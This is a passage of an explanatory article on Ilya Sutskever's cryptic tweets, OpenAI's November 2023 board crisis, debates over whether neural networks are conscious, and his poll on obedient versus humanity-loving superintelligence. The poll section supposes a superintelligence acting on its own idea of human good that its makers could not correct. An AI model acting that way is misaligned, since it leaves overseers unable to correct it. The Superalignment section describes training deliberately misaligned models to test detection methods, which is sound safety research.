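# Ilya Sutskever's cryptic tweets of 2022–2023 and how they were read

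## Sutskever, OpenAI and the board crisis of November 2023

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until May 2024. Between February 2022 and December 2023 he published short posts on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) and explained almost none of them at the time. Some were about AI and others were general maxims. He posted a few during the days in November 2023 when he helped remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then helped bring him back. Journalists, researchers and investors read the posts as hints about what was happening inside the company. How plausible those readings are depends partly on what Sutskever could have known and on what happened that November.

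### Career

Sutskever grew up mostly in Jerusalem, moved to Canada at 16 and took three degrees at the University of Toronto. There he worked for more than a decade with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. In a 2022 U of T Magazine profile, *Heard It Through the AI*, Hinton recalls that Sutskever took one afternoon to finish a coding task that might have taken someone else weeks.

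In 2012 the two of them and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, a neural network that identifies objects in photographs. It won that year's ImageNet competition with a far lower error rate than earlier methods. According to Manning's *What Did Ilya See?*, the opening chapter of a book on Sutskever's ideas, the win helped overturn the skepticism most of the field still felt about neural networks. Google then bought Hinton's small company and hired Sutskever, who later showed that neural networks could also translate between languages. That work contributed to a major upgrade of Google Translate.

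Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI. Altman had invited him to dinner at a Palo Alto hotel with Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, where they discussed one large project that would bring many researchers and engineers together. Two days later Sutskever emailed Altman to say he would like to be involved. *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) quotes a podcast in which Musk called hiring him "one of the toughest recruiting battles I've ever had". As chief scientist, Sutskever led the research behind the GPT language models, and he also sat on the board. He therefore knew what the company was developing and had a vote on who ran it, as did only two other employees, Altman and Brockman.

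### The account

Sutskever said very little in public. Will Douglas Heaven, who interviewed him for *MIT Technology Review* in 2023, wrote that he was much less of a public figure than Altman and gave few interviews. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears* reprints a passage in which Sutskever describes his life as going to work and then going home.

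Wallstreetcn's *OpenOpenAI's Chief Scientist* (2023), an introduction to a translation of Heaven's interview, described Sutskever's Twitter feed as having almost nothing personal in it. He forwarded links to OpenAI's products and, in between, posted fragments of thought, one of which compared graphics chips to bitcoin. SuperX, a third-party service that keeps time-stamped copies of posts, has the original English of many of them. On 27 March 2022 he wrote only "wake up from the deep dream". That December he wrote, "Machine learning is just statistics. On steroids. Lots and lots of steroids." The December post is recognizably a joke about his own field, but the March one could refer to AI (DeepDream is a Google program that makes hallucinatory pictures), politics, or simply waking up.

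Sutskever rarely gave any context for his maxims, so they could fit a great many events. Reporters could not easily get that context from him. In September 2022 Futurism, a technology news site, covered one of his Twitter polls, could not reach him, and told readers it was "left to rely on his Twitter feed for clues". According to Manning, his infrequent posting added to the mystique.

The account's profile was slightly more revealing. Wallstreetcn reported in October 2023 that it read "towards a plurality of humanity loving AGIs". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the intellectual work humans can do, and OpenAI's stated goal is to build it. Sutskever meant "humanity loving" seriously, and he told TIME in 2023 that future systems would be much smarter than people and that by then they should feel toward us the way we feel toward our babies.

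### The Superalignment team

That wish falls within alignment, a field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, or goals that are good for people. In July 2023 Sutskever made aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, his main work. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), he and his colleague Jan Leike announced a new team that they would lead. They warned that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and admitted that nobody knew how to control it.

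The alignment methods of the time relied on people's ability to supervise a model, for instance by rating its answers. The team reasoned that people could not reliably supervise a model much smarter than they were, so those methods would stop working at about the point where they mattered most. It therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and to run it on vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems. Other AI systems would help judge its work during training. The team would then search the automated researcher for bad behavior, and would deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its tests caught them.

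OpenAI gave the team four years and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute means processing capacity, mostly on specialized chips, and it is the scarce resource in AI research. Some critics of the company, including the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, mocked the announcement.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work, all of whom said the team never received anything close to the promised amount. One said OpenAI had never settled whether the figure meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. Managers also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after the board crisis, while another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever may therefore already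 have had a grievance over resources when he wrote his posts in the autumn of 2023, but none of Kahn's sources connected the shortage to any post.

### How a nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations could not pay for the researchers and supercomputers it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit company that could take investors' money. The company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment according to U of T Magazine, and any profit above the cap was to go to the mission of building AI that benefits humanity. The nonprofit's board kept control of both. Microsoft invested $10 billion at the start of 2023 but got no say over who ran the company.

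In early November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three did not, and held no shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a security research center at Georgetown University. The three outsiders were one vote short of a majority, so they needed an insider to remove Altman, and Sutskever voted with them. His vote is a large part of why people went back to his posts afterwards. The outsiders might have acted over a disagreement about governance, but Sutskever worked with the technology every day and had been Altman's colleague for eight years.

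### Timeline

- 17 November 2023 (Friday): The board dismissed Altman, removed Brockman as chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) published the board's explanation, which was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave no example. Brockman resigned from the company immediately.
- 19–20 November: The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.
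- 20 November (Monday): OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. About 500 people had signed at the outset, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day the count was 747 out of 770, as reported in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was one of the early signatories, so he was calling for the resignation of a board on which he still sat. He also posted an apology.
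- 21–22 November: OpenAI announced overnight that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.
- 14 May 2024: Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. The research director, Jakub Pachocki, took over as chief scientist, as Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, reported. By Kahn's account Sutskever had not worked there since Altman's return. Leike resigned the same week, and OpenAI then broke up the Superalignment team, which had about 25 people left.
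- 19 June 2024: Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. The founders promised to avoid "distraction by management overhead or product cycles", in words that Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, quotes from their website. Sutskever has been its chief executive since the summer of 2025.

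Altman's dismissal was reversed quickly because the board had more legal power than practical power. The directors could dismiss him without owing investors an explanation, but they could not keep nearly the entire staff from walking out, and Microsoft was ready to hire those who left.

### Two explanations for the dismissal

One explanation that circulated that weekend was a dispute over safety and speed. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to turn AI into commercial products and how to limit the harm to the public. Fortune (2023) repeated their account and added that the quarrel had come to a head at OpenAI's first developer conference, earlier that month. The New York Times similarly described frustration between the two men over the risks of AI and the company's explosive growth, according to WDBO's *Sam Altman ouster spotlights rift over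 extinction threat posed by AI*, an ABC News story. This account was easy to believe because it fit what people already knew about Sutskever, who had put his name to a warning about human extinction four months before, but his reputation is weak evidence about why he voted as he did.

The other explanation was that the directors had stopped trusting Altman. The board gave this explanation itself, and in its statement on the Friday it did not cite safety or the pace of product releases as a reason. Shear supported this account, writing when he took the job that he had checked the board's reasoning and that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. His word counts for less than a director's would, because he was relaying what he had been told within hours of his appointment. But he had said publicly that he wanted AI development to slow down, so he had no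 obvious motive to play down a dispute about safety.

The two accounts can both be true, because a director who believes that AGI may be dangerous has more reason than most to mind if the chief executive is not fully frank with the board. But Sutskever's posts on powerful AI seem more relevant if the dispute was about safety, and his maxims about character seem more relevant if it was about Altman's honesty.

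While Altman was still out of the job, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told ABC News that it was still unclear exactly why Altman had left. On 25 November, after Altman had returned, *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) reported that key questions remained unanswered and that Musk was asking what had frightened Sutskever into acting. Sutskever did not give a detailed account until 2025, in a deposition (sworn pre-trial testimony) for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

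## The 2022 posts on conscious networks and on obedient or loving AI

On 9 February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, Sutskever wrote without explanation that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". That September he asked his followers whether a superintelligence should obey its makers or love humanity. Futurism called both posts cryptic, and Sutskever later said enough about each in interviews for readers to judge whether they were.

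### What he claimed in February

Sutskever hedged the February post in two ways. With "may", he claimed only that the possibility was open. With "slightly", he qualified the amount of consciousness, which assumes that consciousness comes in degrees. Someone who thinks that a thing either has experiences or has none will reject that assumption. But "today's" makes the claim stronger, because it means he wasn't just speculating about some future machine.

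The two hedges make the claim hard to refute, because a critic would have to show that there is no real chance of even a trace of consciousness. The claim is also not very informative, because Sutskever didn't define consciousness, say which networks he meant, or give a reason for thinking that any of them had it. The obvious candidate was GPT-3, the text-generating model that OpenAI had released in 2020.

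Some readers wondered whether Sutskever knew something the public didn't. SlashGear's *Scientists Just Gave An Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence* raised the possibility that his job gave him an insight few others had, though it also allowed that he was joking or making a prediction. Sutskever did see models before the public did. But "today's large neural networks" also included models built by other companies, and his later explanations relied only on ideas that an outsider could have thought of.

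### The replies

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, answered "Nope", even for very small amounts of consciousness and very large networks. He thought consciousness required a particular "macro-architecture", or large-scale design, which no existing network had. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, wanted to see "deep understanding" of some subject first. By this he meant answering questions at three levels: noticing patterns, predicting what an action will do, and working out what would have happened if things had gone differently. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Is AI conscious already?*, Pearl was agreeing with LeCun. He did reach the same verdict, but he objected to what the networks could do rather than how they were built.

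Pearl's condition is easier to test, so better models could come to satisfy it. Neither of them explained in his reply why consciousness needs what he found missing. Mice are presumably poor at reasoning about what might have been, yet most people think they can feel pain.

Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, replied that the post was true in the sense that "a large field of wheat is slightly pasta". Wheat is an ingredient of pasta, but a bigger field is no closer to being pasta, because somebody still has to mill the grain and make the dough. Likewise, a conscious machine might one day contain a large neural network without the network itself being conscious, whatever its size. This is close to LeCun's point about architecture. Leon Derczynski, of the IT University of Copenhagen, preferred the idea of a teapot orbiting the Sun because "we have good definitions of teapots".

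Jürgen Geuter, a German writer on technology, suggested that the post might be "just a sales pitch" for a startup that runs very simple statistics in very large quantities. Sutskever made much the same joke about statistics that December. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, complained that after every such remark it takes months to get people talking about realistic opportunities and threats again. Al-Sibai quoted both men in *Researchers Furious Over Claim That AI Is Already Conscious*. She ended with a maxim that Sutskever had posted that morning, "Ego is (mostly) the enemy", and took it as a sign that the controversy didn't bother him. She may have been right, but the maxim didn't mention the controversy.

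The sales-pitch charge fits badly with what Sam Altman wrote. Within nine days of the post, he said that GPT-3 or GPT-4 would "very, very likely not be conscious in any way we use that word", and that if they were, it would be a very alien form of consciousness. A company trying to sell a conscious machine would be unlikely to have its chief executive deny that it had one. Last Week in AI's *Neural nets are not "slightly conscious"* took Altman to be defending Sutskever, which is fair if it means defending his right to raise the question. But Altman also reportedly turned the quarrel with LeCun into a recruiting pitch, so OpenAI was willing to use the attention.

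Sutskever also had some support. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, replied "agree", according to *The Black Box Awakens*, a 2022 DeepLearning.AI article. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT, was disappointed to see so many prominent people ridicule the idea, and said it made him less hopeful that the field would take strange but important questions seriously. He had recently helped to chart the growth of AI models and had jokingly drawn a line on the chart above which models were "maybe slightly conscious". GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, were above the line.

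Cuthbertson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence may already be ‘slightly conscious’, AI scientists warn*, overstated Besiroglu's position by presenting him as joining Sutskever in a warning. In the same article, Besiroglu doubts that anyone can draw a line between conscious and non-conscious models, and isn't sure that any of the models are conscious. His complaint was about how people had treated the question. MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) later described how a wrong answer could lead people to torture a conscious AI or to sacrifice human safety for a machine that isn't conscious.

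Much of the disagreement was about the word "consciousness." Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, pointed Sutskever to a 2017 paper in which he and his co-authors argued that the word conflates two kinds of information processing in the brain. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, wanted to split it into thought, perception and sentience (the capacity for good and bad feelings), and found little or none of them in models like GPT-3. He compared the word to "star" before astronomers could tell stars from planets, and he thought there was no fact that could make Sutskever's claim right or wrong.

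### How the hedges got lost

Futurism's first headline, on 10 February, kept Sutskever's "may", but the article dropped it. In a passage that Mind Matters (2022) reprinted, Futurism wrote that he "appears to have claimed that machine consciousness has already arrived". Last Week in AI found several more headlines of this kind within a week. Its editors thought his posts were plainly scattered thoughts, not serious proclamations, and blamed the coverage for the hype, though they also wanted well-known researchers to be more careful.

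In October 2023, Peter Biles wrote in Mind Matters' *So AI is “Slightly Conscious” Now?* that Sutskever had claimed "this week" that "large neural networks are slightly conscious". The post was 20 months old by then, and the quotation leaves out the words just before it that made the claim tentative.

A much larger controversy began in between, in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the Washington Post that LaMDA, the company's chatbot system, was sentient. Google later fired him. Reporters went back to Sutskever's post, and Futurism suggested he could take credit for starting the year's debate. Sutskever may have started the debate in the press, but Lemoine, who said "I know a person when I talk to it," based his belief on his conversations with the chatbot.

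People also disagreed about whether OpenAI had encouraged such beliefs. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI governance there, said people too easily conflate intelligence, creativity and consciousness, but he didn't think OpenAI's communications had contributed to this. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, presented Sutskever's post alongside that denial and reported a sarcastic reply from the linguist Emily Bender, who found it hard to believe that a company that says it is building its way to AGI has no effect on what people think chatbots are.

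Bender has a point about influence, even if Sutskever meant his hedges. Metz (2022) argued in *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?* that the people who explain AI to the public sometimes see what they believe will happen as much as what is happening now, and gave the post as an example. Altman told Metz that researchers were "expressing their excitement in imperfect language". That seems to excuse the post too much, or perhaps to give Sutskever too little credit, since he later made clear that he had chosen the idea deliberately.

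### Sutskever's explanations

In a Stanford talk that the university published in April 2023, an interviewer asked Sutskever about consciousness. He said that the subject had puzzled him since childhood, when he would look at his hand and wonder how it could be his. He also said that testing a machine for consciousness is difficult because a system might behave exactly as a conscious one would and still not be conscious.

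He then proposed an experiment in which researchers would train an AI only on carefully chosen, mundane material about balls, castles and toys, perhaps with several teachers and over the equivalent of some years. Nobody would mention consciousness to it, or talk about experience except in the most superficial way. At the end, they would describe consciousness to it. Sutskever said it would definitely be something to think about if the AI replied that it had been feeling the same thing all along but hadn't known how to put it. If it could go on to talk about it correctly and eloquently, he would find that convincing. Stanford eCorner's *A Test for AI Consciousness* (2023) has the exchange.

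The restricted training is meant to rule out imitation. An ordinary language model is trained on many human descriptions of inner life, so it can produce one whether or not it has an inner life. Sutskever's test would remove those descriptions from the training data. The test would be difficult to carry out, because everyday language about toys is full of words like "want" and "see", and a system trained to be agreeable might just agree. Failure would also prove little, since a dog would fail too. Sutskever said that nobody could run the experiment yet, because AI systems needed far more data than it would allow. A year after his 2022 post, he was still describing the evidence he would like to have, which counts against the idea that he posted because of something he had seen in the lab.

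Sutskever said "slightly" because he thinks consciousness is a matter of degree, as he explained in the same conversation. He suggested that someone who is exhausted and drunk has less of it than usual, and that it probably decreases fairly continuously from large primates through dogs and cats to mice and perhaps insects. If that is right, a very small amount of consciousness is ordinary and might not require much. But that doesn't settle whether a neural network has any. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Metz that the abilities of language models make them no more likely to be sentient than rocks are.

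In October 2023, Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* asked Sutskever about the post. Sutskever laughed but said he hadn't been joking, and brought up the Boltzmann brain. This physics thought experiment is named after Ludwig Boltzmann, who explained heat by the random motion of particles. Given enough time, randomly moving particles will fall into almost any arrangement, however unlikely, including a working brain. That brain would have thoughts and apparent memories of a life it never had, and would then fall apart.

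In Wallstreetcn's translation of the interview, Sutskever said a language model is a little like a brain that is gone when you finish talking to it. Heaven asked whether he meant that something is there while the network is running. Sutskever thought there might be. He wasn't sure, but found the possibility hard to argue against. In MIT Technology Review (2023), Heaven wrote that Sutskever thinks ChatGPT "just might be conscious (if you squint)".

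The comparison deals with one natural objection, that a chatbot has no continuous life because it computes only when somebody sends it a message. A Boltzmann brain has no continuous life either, and we can still imagine it having a moment of experience. But the comparison can't show that a language model has such moments. We grant consciousness to a Boltzmann brain because it is, by definition, physically like a human brain. A language model is not, and LeCun and Shanahan were disputing whether that difference matters.

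Al-Sibai wrote in *Scientist Who Said Neural Networks May Already Be Conscious Leaves OpenAI* (May 2024) that Sutskever "never expounded upon that belief", but he had done so at least twice by then. Sutskever gave no explanation when he posted the claim, and when he later explained himself, he defended the possibility without offering positive evidence for it.

Companies still disagree about AI consciousness. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said in 2025 that AI is not and never will be conscious. Ackerman (2025) replied in *I’ve been researching generative AI for years* that nobody understands consciousness well enough to be certain. Anthropic employs a researcher who works partly on "model welfare", and its staff have publicly discussed letting models opt out of uncomfortable conversations, according to Closer to Truth.

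### The poll of 15 September 2022

In the September poll, Sutskever asked whether the better overall goal for developers was a "deeply obedient ASI" (artificial superintelligence) that faithfully does what its creators ask or one that "truly deeply loves humanity". Futurism called the poll cryptic and joked that he was wondering whether we should treat superintelligences like pets or they should treat us that way. It didn't report how people voted.

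Sutskever didn't say why he was asking, but the question is fairly clear and concerns a basic choice in alignment. People who can give a machine orders can also order it to stop, which is a strong reason to want obedience. But an obedient superintelligence is only as good as whoever commands it. Sutskever had worried about this before, warning in the documentary *iHuman* that AGI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". A superintelligence that loved humanity would depend less on its owner's character, but it would act on its own idea of what is good for people. If its makers had got that idea slightly wrong, they might not be able to correct it.

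His remarks in 2023 put him closer to love than to obedience. He told TIME that human babies are a precedent for a less intelligent being getting much more intelligent ones to act in its interests. Parents care deeply about their children, he said, so "we know that it's possible", and he wanted to know how the imprinting works. In the October interview he called this kind of care the gold standard. Parents regularly overrule their babies for the babies' own good, so taking parenthood as the model largely means giving up obedience as the goal.

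The example of the baby is better evidence that such care can exist than that engineers can produce it. Parents' attachment evolved over a very long time, and mainly toward their own children. Sutskever seems to have recognized the difficulty, since he presented the imprinting as an open question, and the Superalignment team he had just begun to lead was supposed to work on such problems.

He hadn't entirely dropped the idea of control. In a July 2023 interview, transcribed by a LessWrong user in *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, he compared alignment to making sure that a nuclear reactor won't melt down even if there is an earthquake or somebody drives a truck into it. But he said a second problem would remain after that one was solved, because people have interests of their own and "who knows what's going to happen" if they control superintelligences. He hoped that the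 superintelligence would itself help to solve the problems it created, which a merely obedient machine could do only if its owners asked it to.

Three years after the poll, Sutskever was still thinking about both options. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies should aim for an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He thought this might be easier to build than an AI that cares only about human life, "because the AI itself will be sentient". He reasoned that people feel some empathy for animals because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, which is the most efficient way to do it, and that a sentient AI might come to care about other sentient beings in a similar way.

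In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel objected that if AIs are sentient, there could eventually be trillions of them, and an AI that cares about all sentient life would care mostly about other AIs. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one, but he still thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He added that it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, though he didn't know how. He also admitted that we might not like what a sufficiently powerful system did if it single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal like caring for sentient life.

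In the same interview, he discussed obedience by describing a world where every person has an AI that does their bidding. He thought that would be good if it could last. He worried that the AI would earn the person's money, argue for their interests in politics and send them a short report, and the person would say "great, keep it up" and no longer take part in anything. He called that a precarious place to be in.

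The poll makes good sense as a straightforward question about a problem Sutskever went on thinking about, and it doesn't need a hidden event at OpenAI to explain it. His 2025 answer also connects the poll to the February post, because the sentience of AI had become part of his reason for thinking that AI could learn to care. Nobody could have seen that connection in 2022, and we can't assume he already had this argument in mind when he wrote either post. He was also not the only one to use the poll's language. *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'* (Confino, 2024) reports Altman's proposal to have AI ask billions of people about their values.

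## The autumn 2023 posts on intelligence, ego and empathy

On 29 September 2023, seven weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Sutskever posted "Ego is the enemy of growth". A week later he wrote that if you value "intelligence above all other human qualities", then "you're gonna have a bad time". By late October he had also posted "Empathy in life and business is underrated" and "The perfect has destroyed much perfectly good good". Journalists who mentioned these posts before the dismissal treated them as a quirk of his account, but afterwards the posts started to look like remarks about Altman.

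### Where the wording comes from

The intelligence post ends with a stock joke. In a 2002 episode of the cartoon *South Park*, a ski instructor warns beginners that if they "french fry" (keep their skis parallel) when they're supposed to "pizza" (point the tips together to brake), "you're gonna have a bad time". The line became a meme in which people replaced the first half with other mistakes. Sutskever's sentence has the same form, including the "gonna". He didn't mention the cartoon and may have known only the meme, but he probably didn't come up with the wording independently.

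In the cartoon, the line is flat, slightly bored advice about an obvious mistake. Someone who doesn't know the joke could read "a bad time" as a threat, and Wallstreetcn's Chinese version translates back into English as the even grimmer "you will have a bad life".

At least two of the other maxims are variations on familiar sayings. "The perfect is the enemy of the good" is an old proverb, and *Ego Is the Enemy* is the title of a popular 2016 self-help book by Ryan Holiday. Sutskever had already posted "Ego is (mostly) the enemy" in February 2022, during the row over conscious networks, about 19 months before he posted the thought again.

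### How the reading changed

In October, Will Douglas Heaven wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that Sutskever's feed "reads like a scroll of aphorisms", and quoted the posts on intelligence, empathy and the perfect. He used them to lead up to a question about the 2022 consciousness post. Heaven interviewed Sutskever in person but did not report asking whom the posts were about. At the end of the month, Wallstreetcn listed the same three posts, along with the ego post and one about graphics chips, and called them fragmentary thoughts.

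Before 17 November, no one seems to have published anything interpreting these posts as a warning about OpenAI. Somebody may have suggested it in a reply or a private message, but reporters were watching the company closely that autumn and would have welcomed a hint that its chief executive was in trouble.

On 18 November, the day after Altman's dismissal, Ars Technica set the ego post beside reports of a rift between him and Sutskever. Sutskever hadn't named anyone in the post, but a reader who saw it in that context would naturally take it to be about Altman's ego. The post didn't make the reports of a rift any stronger.

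The same day, an X user shared one of Sutskever's October posts as if it were new. Another user submitted a correction through Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) preserves the correction: "The mentioned message is from October. Not from November." It identifies the post only by a link, apparently to the one about intelligence. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, which dates this one to 01:10 UTC on 7 October, the evening of the 6th in San Francisco. The correction never received enough ratings for X to show it to ordinary users. Readers who believed the false date thought Sutskever was commenting on the crisis, but he had written the post six weeks before it.

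On a technology forum, under an item posted on 19 November, a commenter called kromem (2023) quoted Heaven's passage about the aphorisms and guessed that the quarrel went back to an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had put into its Bing search engine in February. As kromem saw it, that version had been trained to love humanity and allowed considerable freedom in its answers, much as Sutskever wanted. When a filter cut off its reply to a user whose child seemed to be in danger, it used the suggested prompts at the bottom of the screen to urge the user to call poison control. OpenAI had replaced this approach with a more restrictive one, and kromem suspected that Altman's hurry to release products had kept the company from going back to it.

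The theory was kromem's guess, and almost nothing in the maxims supports it. It is ingenious, and it matches what Sutskever told Heaven about wanting AI to care for people as parents care for children. But when Sutskever explained his vote under oath, he gave different reasons.

### What Sutskever was doing that autumn

Sutskever testified twice in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in a deposition in October 2025 and in court on 11 May 2026. In the deposition, which lasted nearly 10 hours according to TechStory, he said he had been thinking about removing Altman for "at least a year" before the board acted. He complained that Altman told different people different things, and tended to tell them what they wanted to hear even when he intended something else. This set executives against one another and left them unsure where the company was really going.

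Sutskever said the outside directors had asked him to put his case in writing. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and a separate document about Greg Brockman. He sent the Altman memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email. He said Altman would have found a way to end the discussions if he had learned of them.

Much of the evidence was second-hand. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever conceded that he had believed her accounts without knowing the facts himself. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quotes a reader who wrote, in summarizing the deposition, that Sutskever had plotted with Murati for over a year. "Plotted" is the reader's word, and it goes further than the testimony that he had been considering it, which he could have done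 for a year without taking much action.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* gives a milder version, that he spent about a year thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership. In both versions, the year includes September and October 2023. Helen Toner has also said that in October two executives, whom she didn't name, began telling the directors about their bad experiences with Altman. Sutskever was very probably one of them.

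In sworn video testimony at the trial, Murati, the main source of Sutskever's second-hand evidence, backed up part of what she had told him. She said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, describes one incident in which Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. A lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, and she answered "no". Her testimony is first-hand, but it doesn't confirm everything in the memo.

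The incident also shows how a complaint about honesty could be about safety too. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes a statement Altman made to the board in winter 2022 about the company's joint safety board. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause". According to Fortune (2026), she described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to the board's oversight.

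Sutskever has reasons to present his vote as a considered one, and he now runs a competing company. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that he has been estranged from Altman and Brockman since, despite attempts to reconcile. But he had a strong reason not to help Musk. He valued his OpenAI stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and Musk was asking the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a more ordinary for-profit company. Sutskever's testimony on the conversion suited OpenAI, since he said its mission was "larger than the structure". So his criticism of Altman doesn't look like a favor to Musk. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reports, but the case was about the company's change of structure and didn't settle whether Altman had lied to his colleagues.

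### Were the posts aimed at Altman?

The testimony makes it more likely than it seemed in 2023 that Sutskever was thinking of Altman when he wrote about ego. By 29 September, Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least ten months, and within weeks he was probably talking to the directors.

A year-long window includes everything Sutskever posted from November 2022 on, including his joke that December about machine learning being statistics on steroids. Nobody thinks the joke was about Altman, so linking a post to him takes evidence from its content as well as its date.

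The table gives the five posts that Heaven and Wallstreetcn picked out in October, with a fair guess at what an attentive reader could have concluded from them before the dismissal. Only the first two have exact dates. The other three were online by the end of October but could be older. Sutskever also forwarded product links in this period and probably posted other remarks, so the list is a selection, although Heaven and Wallstreetcn made it without knowing that the dismissal would follow.

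| Post | Date | What a reader could have concluded at the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Ego is the enemy of growth" | 29 September | Somebody's vanity bothers him, possibly his own |
| If you value "intelligence above all other human qualities", then "you're gonna have a bad time" | 6 October, San Francisco time | He thinks clever people overrate cleverness |
| "Empathy in life and business is underrated" | By the end of October | He would like people at work to be kinder |
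| "The perfect has destroyed much perfectly good good" | By the end of October | He thinks people hold back good work for too long |
| A comparison of graphics chips to bitcoin | By the end of October | Chips have become scarce and valuable |

None of these posts would have led anyone to expect a dismissal. The ego post comes closest, but even a reader who was sure it was about a colleague would have had several candidates. Sutskever wrote a document about Brockman too. The summary that Mowshowitz quotes also mentions an older dispute in which Dario Amodei, who later left to found Anthropic, wanted Brockman fired and wanted to run all research himself. The post could also have been about someone outside the company, such as Musk, who had started a rival AI firm that summer. And a reader who settled on Altman might still have predicted that Sutskever would resign, as unhappy executives usually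 do.

Suppose that in early October a well-informed observer gave Altman a 1 in 200 chance of losing his job by the end of the year, and that Sutskever was twice as likely to post a line about ego if he was working to remove Altman as he was otherwise. On seeing the post, the observer should have raised the chance to about 1 in 100, which is still far too low to predict Altman's removal. Both starting figures are invented, but "twice as likely" is probably too high, because Sutskever had posted nearly the same thing in February 2022.

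After 17 November, people knew what had happened and could search the feed for posts that seemed to match. It contained so many general maxims that they were almost bound to find some. They could have matched posts to other events too. If Sutskever had resigned over a lack of computing power for his safety team, the post about chips would have seemed prophetic. If the board had dismissed Altman for releasing products too slowly, people would have quoted the post about the perfect. That post is hard to square with reading the feed as a protest against OpenAI's haste, since its natural meaning is that people should stop polishing their work and release it. The word "growth" causes a similar problem. The New York Times reported that Sutskever was frustrated by the company's explosive growth, so if he meant that kind of growth, he was complaining that ego got in the way of something he wanted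 less of. He more likely meant personal growth, in which case the post has less to do with the company.

The maxims also don't match the memo very well. Sutskever accused Altman of lying and of playing executives off against each other. Someone hinting at this would presumably write about honesty or trust, and none of the five posts does. The empathy post is arguably closer to the complaint than the ego post, because setting people against each other shows little empathy. But Sutskever could equally have been reminding himself to be kind while he secretly built a case against a colleague.

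Sutskever's secrecy is a reason to doubt that he was sending signals. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would stop the discussions if he heard of them, so it would have been odd to advertise the quarrel on X, where Altman could read it. He may still have been venting, partly about Altman, and the testimony makes that quite plausible for the ego post. But a person who vents isn't trying to tell the public anything, and Sutskever doesn't seem to have said whom he meant.

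### Other readings of the intelligence post

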